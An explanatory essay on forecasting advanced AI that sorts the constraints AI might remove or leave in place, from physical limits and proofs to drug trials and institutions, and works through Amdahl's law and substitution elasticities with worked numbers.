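# Forecasting AI outcomes when the constraints themselves may change

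## Why ordinary forecasting methods struggle with advanced AI

Forecasting advanced AI means estimating when AI systems will become far more capable than earlier ones, how widely people will use them, and what will follow. Much of this work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with several competing definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses the term mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields. Officials, investors and AI companies plan around such forecasts. Like all long-range forecasts, they are difficult because they concern distant dates and rely on little data. They are also difficult because advanced AI might change conditions that forecasters normally assume will stay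 roughly the same.

### What an ordinary forecast holds fixed

Predicting next year's electricity demand is an ordinary forecasting problem. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes a forecast every month. In November 2026, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast that the electric power sector would generate almost 4,390 billion kilowatt-hours that year, 2.7% more than in 2025, and that output would grow another 1.2% in 2027. The agency expected businesses and factories to use more power in 2027 and a milder summer to lower household use.

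EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook Retail Electricity Sales Module* (2023) sets out the method behind the demand figures. The agency fits equations to past monthly data. For households, leaving out general inflation and a few technical terms, the equation looks like this:

use per household = a + b₁ × electricity price + b₂ × income + b₃ × hot weather + b₄ × cold weather

Here a and b₁ to b₄ are parameters, quantities in a model that the forecaster has to estimate. For shops and offices, the agency adds private employment to the inputs, and for factories it replaces the weather with an index of industrial production. The weather forecast comes from government meteorologists, and the income and employment forecasts come from a commercial model of the economy. Analysts can then adjust the output by hand for events that the equations handle badly, such as a long power cut.

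To get from these equations to a number for 2027, the agency has to hold a good deal fixed:

- The weights that fit past months must also fit future ones. If income and electricity use rose together before, they go on doing so.
- Air conditioners, furnaces and motors work much as they did last year.
- The power plants of 2027 are those that exist now, plus the ones their owners plan to open and minus the ones they plan to close.
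- Laws stay in place. For the agency's longer-range outlook, EIA's *Summary of Legislation and Regulations Included in the Annual Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) gives a cut-off date for the rules in the model, December 2024.

These assumptions cause little error over twelve months. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting* (Agovic, 2026) compared the agency's forecasts from 2004 to 2024 with the outcomes and found that its year-ahead forecasts of total power generation missed by 3.3% on average. But the typical error for wholesale electricity prices, which jump with sudden shocks, was 68% to 88%, depending on the region.

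The electricity forecast already includes AI as a source of demand. Utility Dive (2026) reported that the EIA had cut its figure for 2026 from 4,382 to 4,327 billion kilowatt-hours within a month, after checking how much demand from large users had materialised. By November the figure was back near 4,390. All three numbers are within 1.5% of one another. EIA (2026) also modelled a high-demand case, in which growth was 50% above the baseline in regions with many data centres and one percentage point above it elsewhere. That case is a scenario, meaning a detailed description of one way the future could go, with or without a probability attached. It changes only the growth rates in the model.

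### What advanced AI could change

A constraint is anything that limits which outcomes people can reach or how fast they can reach them, such as a physical law, a slow experiment, a scarce input or a legal rule. The bottleneck is the constraint that sets the overall pace once other steps have become faster. An electricity forecaster looking one year ahead can treat nearly all constraints as fixed, but someone forecasting the world of 2045, with AGI arriving before then, must allow for more of them to change.

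Technology is the clearest example of a constraint that may change. If AI systems do good research in materials or engineering, they may find cheaper ways to generate power or ways to use less of it, and the weights that analysts fitted to the old equipment will then describe machines that are being replaced. The speed of research may change as well. One definition of AGI that Sarma and colleagues review is a system that can do all or nearly all of the work of AI research, so that better systems speed up the research that produces better systems. In February 2026 OpenAI described its GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself".

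Institutions can also change, in ways that either speed or slow the use of AI. A government might rewrite its rules to speed adoption, or a developer might keep a powerful system in-house for legal or strategic reasons. Sarma and colleagues list several things that could cause another "winter", a long slump in AI progress: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tight credit, public backlash, or regulation. They mostly set that possibility aside and assume that investment and improvement continue, though at varying rates. Forecasters have to hold some things fixed to calculate anything, and the hard part is choosing which.

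The same trouble affects the choice of evidence. A forecaster can take an inside view, predicting from the details of the case at hand, or an outside view, setting those details aside and asking how similar cases turned out. Past cases similar enough to supply a base rate are called a reference class. *Kahneman's planning anecdote* reproduces a story that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo used to explain the difference. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. After about a year, he asked every member to write down how many more months a complete draft would take, and they guessed from the inside view. A colleague then compared the team with others that had tried something similar, and the prospects looked grim. Retelling the story in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy of that comparison a fluke. He argued that, in general,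 the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen".

Much of the dispute over AGI is about which reference class to use, a choice that is easy enough for a school curriculum. Forecasters who compare AGI to electric motors will expect slow effects, while those who compare it to popular software will expect fast ones. Someone who thinks the nearest precedent is the appearance of human beings among other animals has a reference class with one member. Taking the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the particular case, works no better because nobody has built the systems yet.

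One way to proceed while the background is unsettled is to write the assumption into the question. A conditional forecast gives a probability for one event on the assumption that another has happened. Take two forecasters who agree that AI will have measurably changed employment by 2040 with a probability of 60% if AGI exists by 2032, and 10% if it does not. The first thinks AGI by 2032 is 80% likely, the second 20%. Their overall probabilities come out far apart:

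- 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50%
- 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20%

The forecasters agree about jobs, so the whole gap between their forecasts comes from when they expect AGI. Sarma and colleagues also have a practical reason for recommending conditional questions. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance.

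### Capability, deployment and societal change

Before two dates can conflict, they have to be dates for the same thing. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages to which a forecast of AGI might refer:

| Stage | What has happened | Who tends to forecast it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it | Computer scientists and AI researchers |
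| Deployment | Widely used products or workflows include that ability | Fewer forecasters aim at this stage directly |
| Societal change | Measurable effects appear in productivity, jobs, security or relations between states | Economists |

A researcher might predict AGI by 2030 while an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, and they may even agree that a laboratory will build the system in 2030 and employers will take fifteen years to reorganise around it. The wording of a question can hide a similar difference in what is being forecast. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

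How long the gaps will last is also uncertain. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. If AI were deployed in 2032, a similar lag would put its large effects between 2052 and 2072. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, because software spreads over existing networks. The two cases are only loosely comparable, since the ChatGPT figure counts people who tried a product rather than measuring the delay before economic results. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike an electric motor, could help with its own deployment and so shorten the delay. They advise against assuming that the historical gaps will hold.

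Some AI systems may do damage before many people use them, such as those that can help someone break into computer networks. Sarma and colleagues therefore tie safety and security measures to the capability stage, while policies on jobs and schooling can follow the economic effects as they appear.

Sorting forecasts by stage removes only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Much of the remaining disagreement goes back to an argument that is more than sixty years old.

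### Good's machine and Vinge's wall

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

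Others had anticipated some of this. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that machines able to learn would soon outstrip human powers, and notes that Good himself was already writing of an "explosion" in 1959.

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought that his own theory of the brain would partly explain its behaviour. He declined to guess about the machines after it. Other machines would design them, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" A forecaster who accepts Good's argument can predict developments up to the first ultraintelligent machine but has no means of predicting what follows, because machines will then do the inventing.

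Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has a gap. He shows that a better designer could produce better designs, but an explosion also requires that design be what limits progress. If each new generation of machines needs a factory that takes three years to build, even the best designs will have to wait until the factory is finished. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

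In his best-known statement on the subject, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the name "Singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and described it as "a point where our models must be discarded". His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a magazine column of January 1983 as his first piece in print on the subject. "Perhaps it was the science-fiction writers who felt the first concrete impact", Vinge suggested in 1993, because writers of "hard" science fiction try to tell specific stories about what technology may do. They had once been able to set their grandest inventions millions of years ahead. Now they felt "an opaque wall across the future". Their most careful extrapolations soon ran into the unknowable, and even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to a time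 after humans.

People often repeat this as a finding about science fiction. Vinge offered it as an insider's impression, with a "perhaps" in front, and cited no count of stories or writers. The "perhaps" survives in *Technological Singularity* (1993), the version he published in *Whole Earth Review*. Another phrase changed: there it is "our old models" that people must discard, which leaves rather more room for new ones. (Whether such stories distort the judgment of those who read them is a different question from whether anyone can write them.)

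Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, judging largely from the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also said that if hardware performance leveled off in the early 2000s, it would be a sign that he was wrong. His forecast of capability could therefore be checked against events. He placed the limit of forecasting at societal change, for which he said he had only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind.

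### Parameter, structural and deep uncertainty

Most of the uncertainty in an AI forecast is less extreme than Vinge's wall. Under parameter uncertainty, the forecaster accepts the form of a model but does not know the right value of some quantity in it. Under structural uncertainty, the form itself may be wrong, with missing steps or mistaken causal links. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction between estimation error, which more data can usually reduce, and approximation error, which comes from the model and persists however much data there is.

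They give the example of an AI system that screens out phishing, the fraudulent messages attackers use to try to get into a network. Suppose each message has one chance in a thousand of getting through, and an attacker sends a hundred. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. But the true rate might be two in a thousand, which would make the chance about 18%. This uncertainty about the rate is called parameter uncertainty, and a longer record of blocked messages would reduce it.

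But real attackers learn from failure, as Touzet and colleagues point out, so their attempts are not independent. If the first fifty messages teach the attacker enough to raise the chance of success to 2% for each of the other fifty, the overall risk becomes 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 65%. (The rates are invented for illustration.) Refining the original one-in-a-thousand estimate would not have revealed this, because the error was in assuming that every attempt had the same chance of success.

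Deep uncertainty exists when people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes. For example, they might disagree in all these ways about what share of national income will go to wages thirty years after the first AGI. An economist might model AGI on electrification and expect a slow shift between occupations. Someone persuaded by Good would model runaway improvement in AI that soon leaves human labour counting for little. Someone persuaded by Vinge would doubt that wages and national income will still describe whatever exists by then. Better wage statistics would not resolve this disagreement, and averaging the answers would not help much because the person persuaded by Vinge has not given a number.

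A forecaster of advanced AI therefore has to start at an earlier step than the EIA does, by separating the constraints that AI could remove from those that would remain however capable it became. The forecaster can base calculations on the constraints that remain. The next step is to write a scenario that events could contradict, while watching how a vivid story affects one's own sense of the odds. Trends can then suggest dates. If a harm depends on several things going wrong in turn, the forecaster has to estimate how likely each step is and how the steps depend on one another. Experts and practised forecasters can supply some of these numbers and challenge others. Finally, the forecaster has to state the result with its uncertainty and decide what to do, usually well before anyone can know whether the forecast was right.

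## Deciding which constraints AI could remove

A forecaster can list everything that limits the outcome, then ask whether capable AI would remove each limit, loosen it or leave it unchanged, and by when. The date matters because a limit that AI removes after twenty years still applies throughout a ten-year forecast.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. Amodei proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He lists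 five things that would still limit it: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human rules and habits, and physical law.

A forecaster can use this list for sorting after two changes. Data is only one of several inputs that can run short, along with energy and chips. And limits that people believe in but have never proved need a class of their own, because AI might overturn them without breaking any law. That makes six classes, each with its own tests:

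| Constraint | AI removes it if | AI loosens it if | AI leaves it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical laws and proved theorems | The law or the proof turns out to contain a mistake | People get the same benefit by a route that the law does not cover | Performance nears the calculated limit and stops improving |
| Limits believed but not proved | Someone produces a counterexample or a working device | A new method beats the old record but stays within the supposed limit | Someone proves that the limit holds |
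| Time: experiments, trials, construction | A new kind of measurement or design makes the wait unnecessary | The same step finishes sooner, or many run at once | Design and analysis speed up, but projects take as long as before |
| Scarce inputs: energy, chips, data | A substitute replaces the input | Supply grows, or each unit yields more | Prices climb and projects queue |
| Unpredictability | Forecasts stay accurate far beyond the point where measurement errors should swamp them | Better measurements extend the forecast a little | More computing power adds almost nothing |
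| Human limits: law, trust, coordination | Institutions drop the requirement | Institutions reach decisions of the same quality faster | Capable systems exist, but approval times and habits stay the same |

A single obstacle often belongs in several categories. A clinical trial is slow partly because bodies respond slowly and partly because of paperwork, and AI may shorten the paperwork without making bodies respond faster. Forecasters should split such an obstacle into its parts before judging whether AI could remove each one.

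Amodei expects many of these limits to hold at first and then give way. AI might develop experiments on cells that replace experiments on live animals, or help to build a larger particle accelerator when physicists lack data. In a forum discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader went further and doubted that anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks have no workaround. That is a fair objection to calling a limit permanent, but a weaker one to a forecast with a date, since somebody would have to find the workaround, build it and get permission to use it by then.

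### How much room physics leaves

Physical laws are the safest constraints to hold fixed, but many of the limits they set are so far beyond present practice that they rule out very little. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a research note for the organisation Forethought, estimates how much room these laws leave for AI itself to improve. It measures that room in effective compute, which combines computing power with how efficiently software uses it.

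The calculation for chips starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It allows at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If each arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, a chip can do at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips do about 10¹³, so the limit allows a three-million-fold improvement. Current manufacturing methods allow only about a 200-fold improvement, so most of the gain would need technology nobody has yet. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information, so a reversible computer, which erases nothing, could be more efficient than this.

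Energy is scarce now, but its physical limit is far off. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. They suppose that this share could grow a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could raise total energy supply about 3,000-fold, which together would give AI 300,000 times as much energy. Capturing all of the sun's energy would multiply that by another billion. A forecaster would still need to estimate how fast anyone can install the panels. *The Industrial Explosion*, a forum essay, describes one way AI could speed up this work before capable robots exist. AI could direct human manual workers and make them nearly as productive as today's best workers, or more so. The essay adds that the pace would depend on regulation and on how readily people adapt.

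The software figure is the least certain, and it comes from a comparison with people rather than from a physical law. Davidson and colleagues take a human lifetime of learning to require 10²⁴ operations and assume that GPT-6, then a future model, would need 10²⁹ to train, or 100,000 times as many. They also guess that brains fall short of the ideal by a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹². The total room for improvement is then a factor of between 10⁹ and 10¹⁷, a hundred-million-fold range, and they use its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 10¹³.

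Multiplying the estimates for software, chips and Earth-based energy gives a possible increase of about 10²⁴-fold. Davidson and colleagues call their note rough, and they leave out human constraints because physical limits are easier to analyse. They also say that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physics does. The calculation therefore supports only the conclusion that forecasters should not count on the laws of physics to stop AI soon.

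### Two beliefs about computation

In the autumn of 2026, AI settled two old questions about limits on what computers can do efficiently. Most specialists had believed both limits were real, but AI disproved one and proved the other.

The limit that no longer holds concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which consists of a set of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives a position for each of three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its given position. The goal is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Checking one setting is easy, but trying them all takes up to 2ⁿ attempts for n switches, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred switches.

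Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, every method would need at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest cases, where n is the number of switches and c is a fixed number greater than zero. A cleverer method might have a smaller exponent, but the exponent would still grow in proportion to the number of switches.

The evidence for the hypothesis was mostly a long record of failure. Beame (2024) wrote in *CSE 599I Course Notes* that more than fifty years of effort had produced methods that barely improved on trying everything, and that it was reasonable to conjecture that the problem really was that hard. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* cites an Anthropic estimate that more than 800 papers assumed the hypothesis. But The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* describes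 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams as a longtime sceptic who felt vindicated by what followed.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation of the hypothesis, and Anthropic published its own within hours. OpenAI's model had found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of switches, so no fixed c works. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the model found the proof on 16 October and that the company confirmed it the next day with Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Many papers had proved that if the hypothesis is true, some other problem is also hard. Those proofs are still correct, but they no longer give a reason to think the other problem is hard. In NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, the computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov said that about fifty of his own papers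 might become irrelevant or need another look.

A method that is faster on very large problems may still be useless on the problems people have. Suppose, with formulas invented for illustration, that the old method takes 2^(n/3) steps for n switches and the new one takes 2^(20√n). With 900 switches, the new method is far slower, needing 2⁶⁰⁰ steps to the old one's 2³⁰⁰. The two are equally fast at 3,600 switches, but each then needs 2¹²⁰⁰ steps, more than any computer could ever carry out. Geekweek describes the real algorithm's practical effect so far as very limited because of the enormous hardware it would require.

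Something similar applies to a result that OpenAI published in November on the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners use constantly. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the number of steps fell from roughly n × log n to n × √(log n). For a million data points, that reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 4.5, but the saving would vanish if each new step took five times as long.

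The limit that held concerns grids of numbers called matrices. For a two-by-two matrix with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives the permanent, ad + bc. Both extend to larger matrices, and NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that for a thirteen-by-thirteen matrix each formula has more than six billion terms. A shortcut computes that determinant in a few thousand steps. Nobody had found one for the permanent, and in 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of his conjecture, showing that no procedure made of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the matrix's size. Specialists write this as VP ≠ VNP.

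Before October, both limits were believed but not proved. The Exponential Time Hypothesis has since been disproved, and Valiant's conjecture has become a theorem, so a forecaster can safely hold it fixed. But the theorem covers only exact answers for matrices in general. For matrices without negative entries, computers can already estimate the permanent efficiently by random sampling. Neither result settles the better-known question of P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.

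The hardest cases can also give a misleading picture of ordinary ones. According to MIT lecture notes on 3-SAT and related problems, computers often solve such problems very efficiently in practice. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes work on another famously hard problem, finding the shortest round trip through many places. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. By June researchers had shown that no tour could be more than 69 units shorter, and in May 2004 they proved that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest possible.

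For each constraint, a forecaster would like to know the best result so far and a proven limit on any result. For the energy efficiency of chips, the best result is 10¹³ operations per joule and the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹. For the time it takes to test a drug or train a surgeon, only the best result is known, and people often treat it as the limit. "Impossible" has often meant only that nobody had done it, though not always, as the permanent shows. Two cases are too few to estimate how often beliefs that something is impossible turn out to be wrong, especially since AI companies announce the questions their systems settle more readily than the ones they don't.

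### What better prediction could buy

In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even a large gain in computing power extends forecasts only a little. Amodei gives the example of three bodies moving under one another's gravity. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Measuring it a million times more accurately extends the forecast by about twenty days.

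People disagree about how much of the social world is like this. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections, because they think such teams are already close to the minimum unavoidable error. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, argues that there is no reason evolution would have brought people to the best possible forecasting score. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never meant a biological limit, and that the unavoidable error shrinks when better polls become available.

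To test the dispute, forecasters could give people and AI the same data and see whether extra computation keeps improving the AI's score. If it does, the unpredictability came partly from too little thinking. If the score improves only with better data, the forecaster should reclassify the obstacle as a scarce input.

### Whether institutions set the pace

Unlike Davidson and colleagues, who set human constraints aside, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their forecast on them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, as electricity did, even if AI methods keep improving quickly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, adopting those products, and changing organisations and laws to make their use worthwhile. Each stage has its own factors that slow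 it. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* list several, including researchers herding around popular ideas, products that are capable but unreliable, users who learn slowly, and laws and norms that have to change.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example compares chess with driving. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* recounts, the program AlphaZero needed three hours of play against itself to surpass every human chess player. Self-driving cars took about two decades, because each version had to gather experience on real roads and safety concerns limited how quickly companies could add cars. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gaining valuable new knowledge about people to be more like driving. Learning which drug or economic policy works requires trying it on people, and they think societies will not, and should not, allow such experiments to multiply rapidly.

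AI Futures Project has three replies. First, teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours, so the two decades reflect how much experience the AI needed to learn each lesson, and future AI may need less. Second, the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, will determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may have been slow to adopt official prediction tools, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Third, AI companies face little regulation of their own use of AI, so they could develop far more capable systems internally and then use them to help bureaucracies simplify their procedures.

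The reply about teenagers is more convincing about the time needed to learn than about the time needed to prove safety. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a new system must drive about 300 million miles without one before anyone can be 95% confident that it does better. Learning faster would not reduce the miles required. A larger fleet would cover them sooner, but someone would have to allow more unproven cars on the road.

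The two sides disagree about doctors partly because they are counting different things. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for tasks that included transcribing notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They also answer more generally that AI cannot overcome an external bottleneck by improving its own design. For example, American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of failing to modernise it are obvious. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves recursively.

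Aggressive users can set the pace of AI adoption where they can act alone. A doctor can consult a chatbot without asking anyone, and a laboratory can let its own model write its code. But approving a drug or redesigning the airspace requires other people's consent, so the slowest party who must agree sets the pace. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a published conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, makes a similar point. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, says that the most cautious users determine when AI has replaced the last job, but she is more concerned with where explosive consequences might first appear. Rules restrain harmful uses less than helpful ones, so someone forecasting the first AI-assisted catastrophe should give human limits less weight than someone forecasting national productivity.

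Narayanan also said that the most convincing evidence against his view would be a real-world skill developed almost entirely in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. When Cotra asked about AI companies letting their own systems lead teams and move significant sums of money, he agreed that this would substantially change his views.

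The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis meets neither test. A computer could check the proof within a day, and finding it involved no patients, customers or regulators, so the achievement is closer to AlphaZero's chess than to driving. It does weaken a related claim by Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI can go far beyond people on relatively few real-world mental tasks, because research mathematics now looks like one of those tasks.

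### How much sooner could a new drug reach patients?

Suppose a new drug takes, in round numbers, twelve years from the choice of a disease to the first prescriptions: four to design the compound, one for animal tests, six for human trials, and one for approval and first supplies. All six classes of constraint affect the total, though not equally.

Chemical reactions and cell division take time, but physical law doesn't require anything close to twelve years.

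Unproved beliefs matter more, such as many developers' assumption that laboratory results will never be enough to tell whether a compound helps people. Amodei thinks that better cell and animal models, or even simulations, may reduce the number of rounds of trials. A convincing test would be for an AI system to predict trial results so accurately that regulators began to ask for fewer trials. Amodei also gives CRISPR as an example of a delay that only a missing idea explains. Biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes.

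Waiting for results is another constraint. Animal experiments can take months, and human ones often take years. If a trial measures how many patients are alive after five years, a smarter analyst still has to wait, unless an earlier sign such as a blood marker reliably predicts survival. Amodei grants that if AI doubled the human lifespan within ten years, people might not know it by then.

The scarce inputs include good data, laboratory space and trial patients. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs 16 ÷ d² patients in each group, where d is the drug's average benefit measured in standard deviations. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, and one four times as effective needs 25. But however well a drug works, a trial has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case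 of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand.

Individual reactions will probably remain hard to predict because human metabolism is complicated. Trials deal with this by comparing averages across many people, so unpredictability means they need more patients, but they can still get a result.

Law and trust affect how much evidence regulators require. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been possible. The case shows that institutions can move much faster than usual. But it was unusually favorable, because people were infected quickly enough during the pandemic for the trials to produce early results, which would not happen in trials for a slow-growing cancer.

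The table compares the twelve-year path with two others. In one, AI does the design work ten times as fast and changes nothing else. In the other, it also finds a drug with a large effect, an early marker shortens the trials, and regulators respond quickly.

| Stage | Years now | Faster design only | Faster design, strong drug, quick approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Animal tests | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
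| Human trials | 6 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Approval and supply | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 12 | 8.4 | 3.0 |

Tenfold faster design alone brings the drug to patients only 1.4 times as fast. With the other changes it arrives four times as fast. Amodei is more optimistic and thinks a drug that works really well could go from start to finish in about a year, which would be twelve times as fast. His larger forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years also relies on running many projects at once. That would give patients more new drugs each year without shortening the wait for any one of them. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments can't start until others have produced results.

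Most of the gap between the last two columns comes from human trials, which account for 4.2 of the 5.4 years. A forecaster with time to research only one constraint should therefore choose human trials, and find out how short a trial can be when a drug works well and how often AI is likely to find such drugs.

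## Calculating outcomes when some constraints remain

In the drug example, designing the compound ten times faster cut a twelve-year path only to 8.4 years, because testing and approval still took eight. Computer engineers run into the same problem when they speed up one part of a program, and they have a formula for it, Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work AI can accelerate, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. For the drug, p is 4/12 and s is 10, so the whole path takes 2/3 + 1/30, or 0.7, of the original time, and the drug arrives 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast.

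### The share that stays slow

Suppose AI makes 90% of a project 100 times faster. The project then takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of its original time, which makes it 9.2 times faster overall. If AI makes 99% of it 1,000 times faster, the project takes 0.01 + 0.00099 of its original time and goes about 91 times faster.

Nearly all of that improvement comes from the larger share. With p at 90%, raising s from 100 to 1,000 only increases the result from 9.2 to 9.9. The result stays below 1/(1 − p), which is 10 here, however large s gets. When p is close to 100%, small differences in p produce large differences in the speedup. Two forecasters who both set s at 1,000, but put the unaccelerated share at 1% and 2%, will predict speedups of 91 and 48.

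Few organisations measure that remainder, and the figures that AI companies publish measure other things. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) includes several of these figures. AI wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development work on its own, with only high-level human supervision, in March 2026, and 26% by August. Using 80% as p would give a ceiling of 5, and using 26% would give 1.35. Neither figure is p, because p is a share of time. AI may write a lot of code that people would never have bothered to write, and the 26% leaves out work that people still do themselves but finish sooner with AI's help. To find p, a company would need to know how long each step took before AI, including the waiting and the checking.

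The share can also change as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two separate effects of better technology on AI research: each unit of computing power does more research, which raises s in Amdahl's law, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks, which raises p. If people must do 10% of the work, greater efficiency can speed up research at most tenfold, but cutting their part to 5% raises that limit to twentyfold.

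Amdahl's law assumes that every project keeps the same mix of steps when one step becomes faster. In practice, people change the mix. A chemist whose simulations take almost no time will run more of them and send fewer compounds to the laboratory.

### Replacing one input with another

Economists often describe this kind of replacement with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. For two inputs with equal weights, AI work (A) and everything else (B), it is

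output = (½A^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily people replace one input with the other. If AI work becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other input and users respond by raising the ratio of AI work to that input by 2%, the elasticity is 2. If they raise it by only 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. Planes and pilots have an elasticity close to zero, because an extra pilot is a poor replacement for a missing plane.

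Let both inputs start at 1, then raise AI work to 100 and leave the other where it is:

- **σ = 0.5.** Here ρ is −1, so output is 1 ÷ (½ × 1/100 + ½) = 1 ÷ 0.505, or about 2. Even unlimited AI work would only bring it to exactly 2.
- **σ = 1.** Here ρ is 0 and the formula would divide by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches √(A × B), which is √100 = 10.
- **σ = 2.** Here ρ is ½, so output is (½ × 10 + ½)² = 5.5², or about 30.

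A hundredfold increase in AI work can double output or multiply it by 30, depending on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which nobody can observe directly. Amdahl's law is the σ = 0.5 case, with weights of p and 1 − p instead of one half each.

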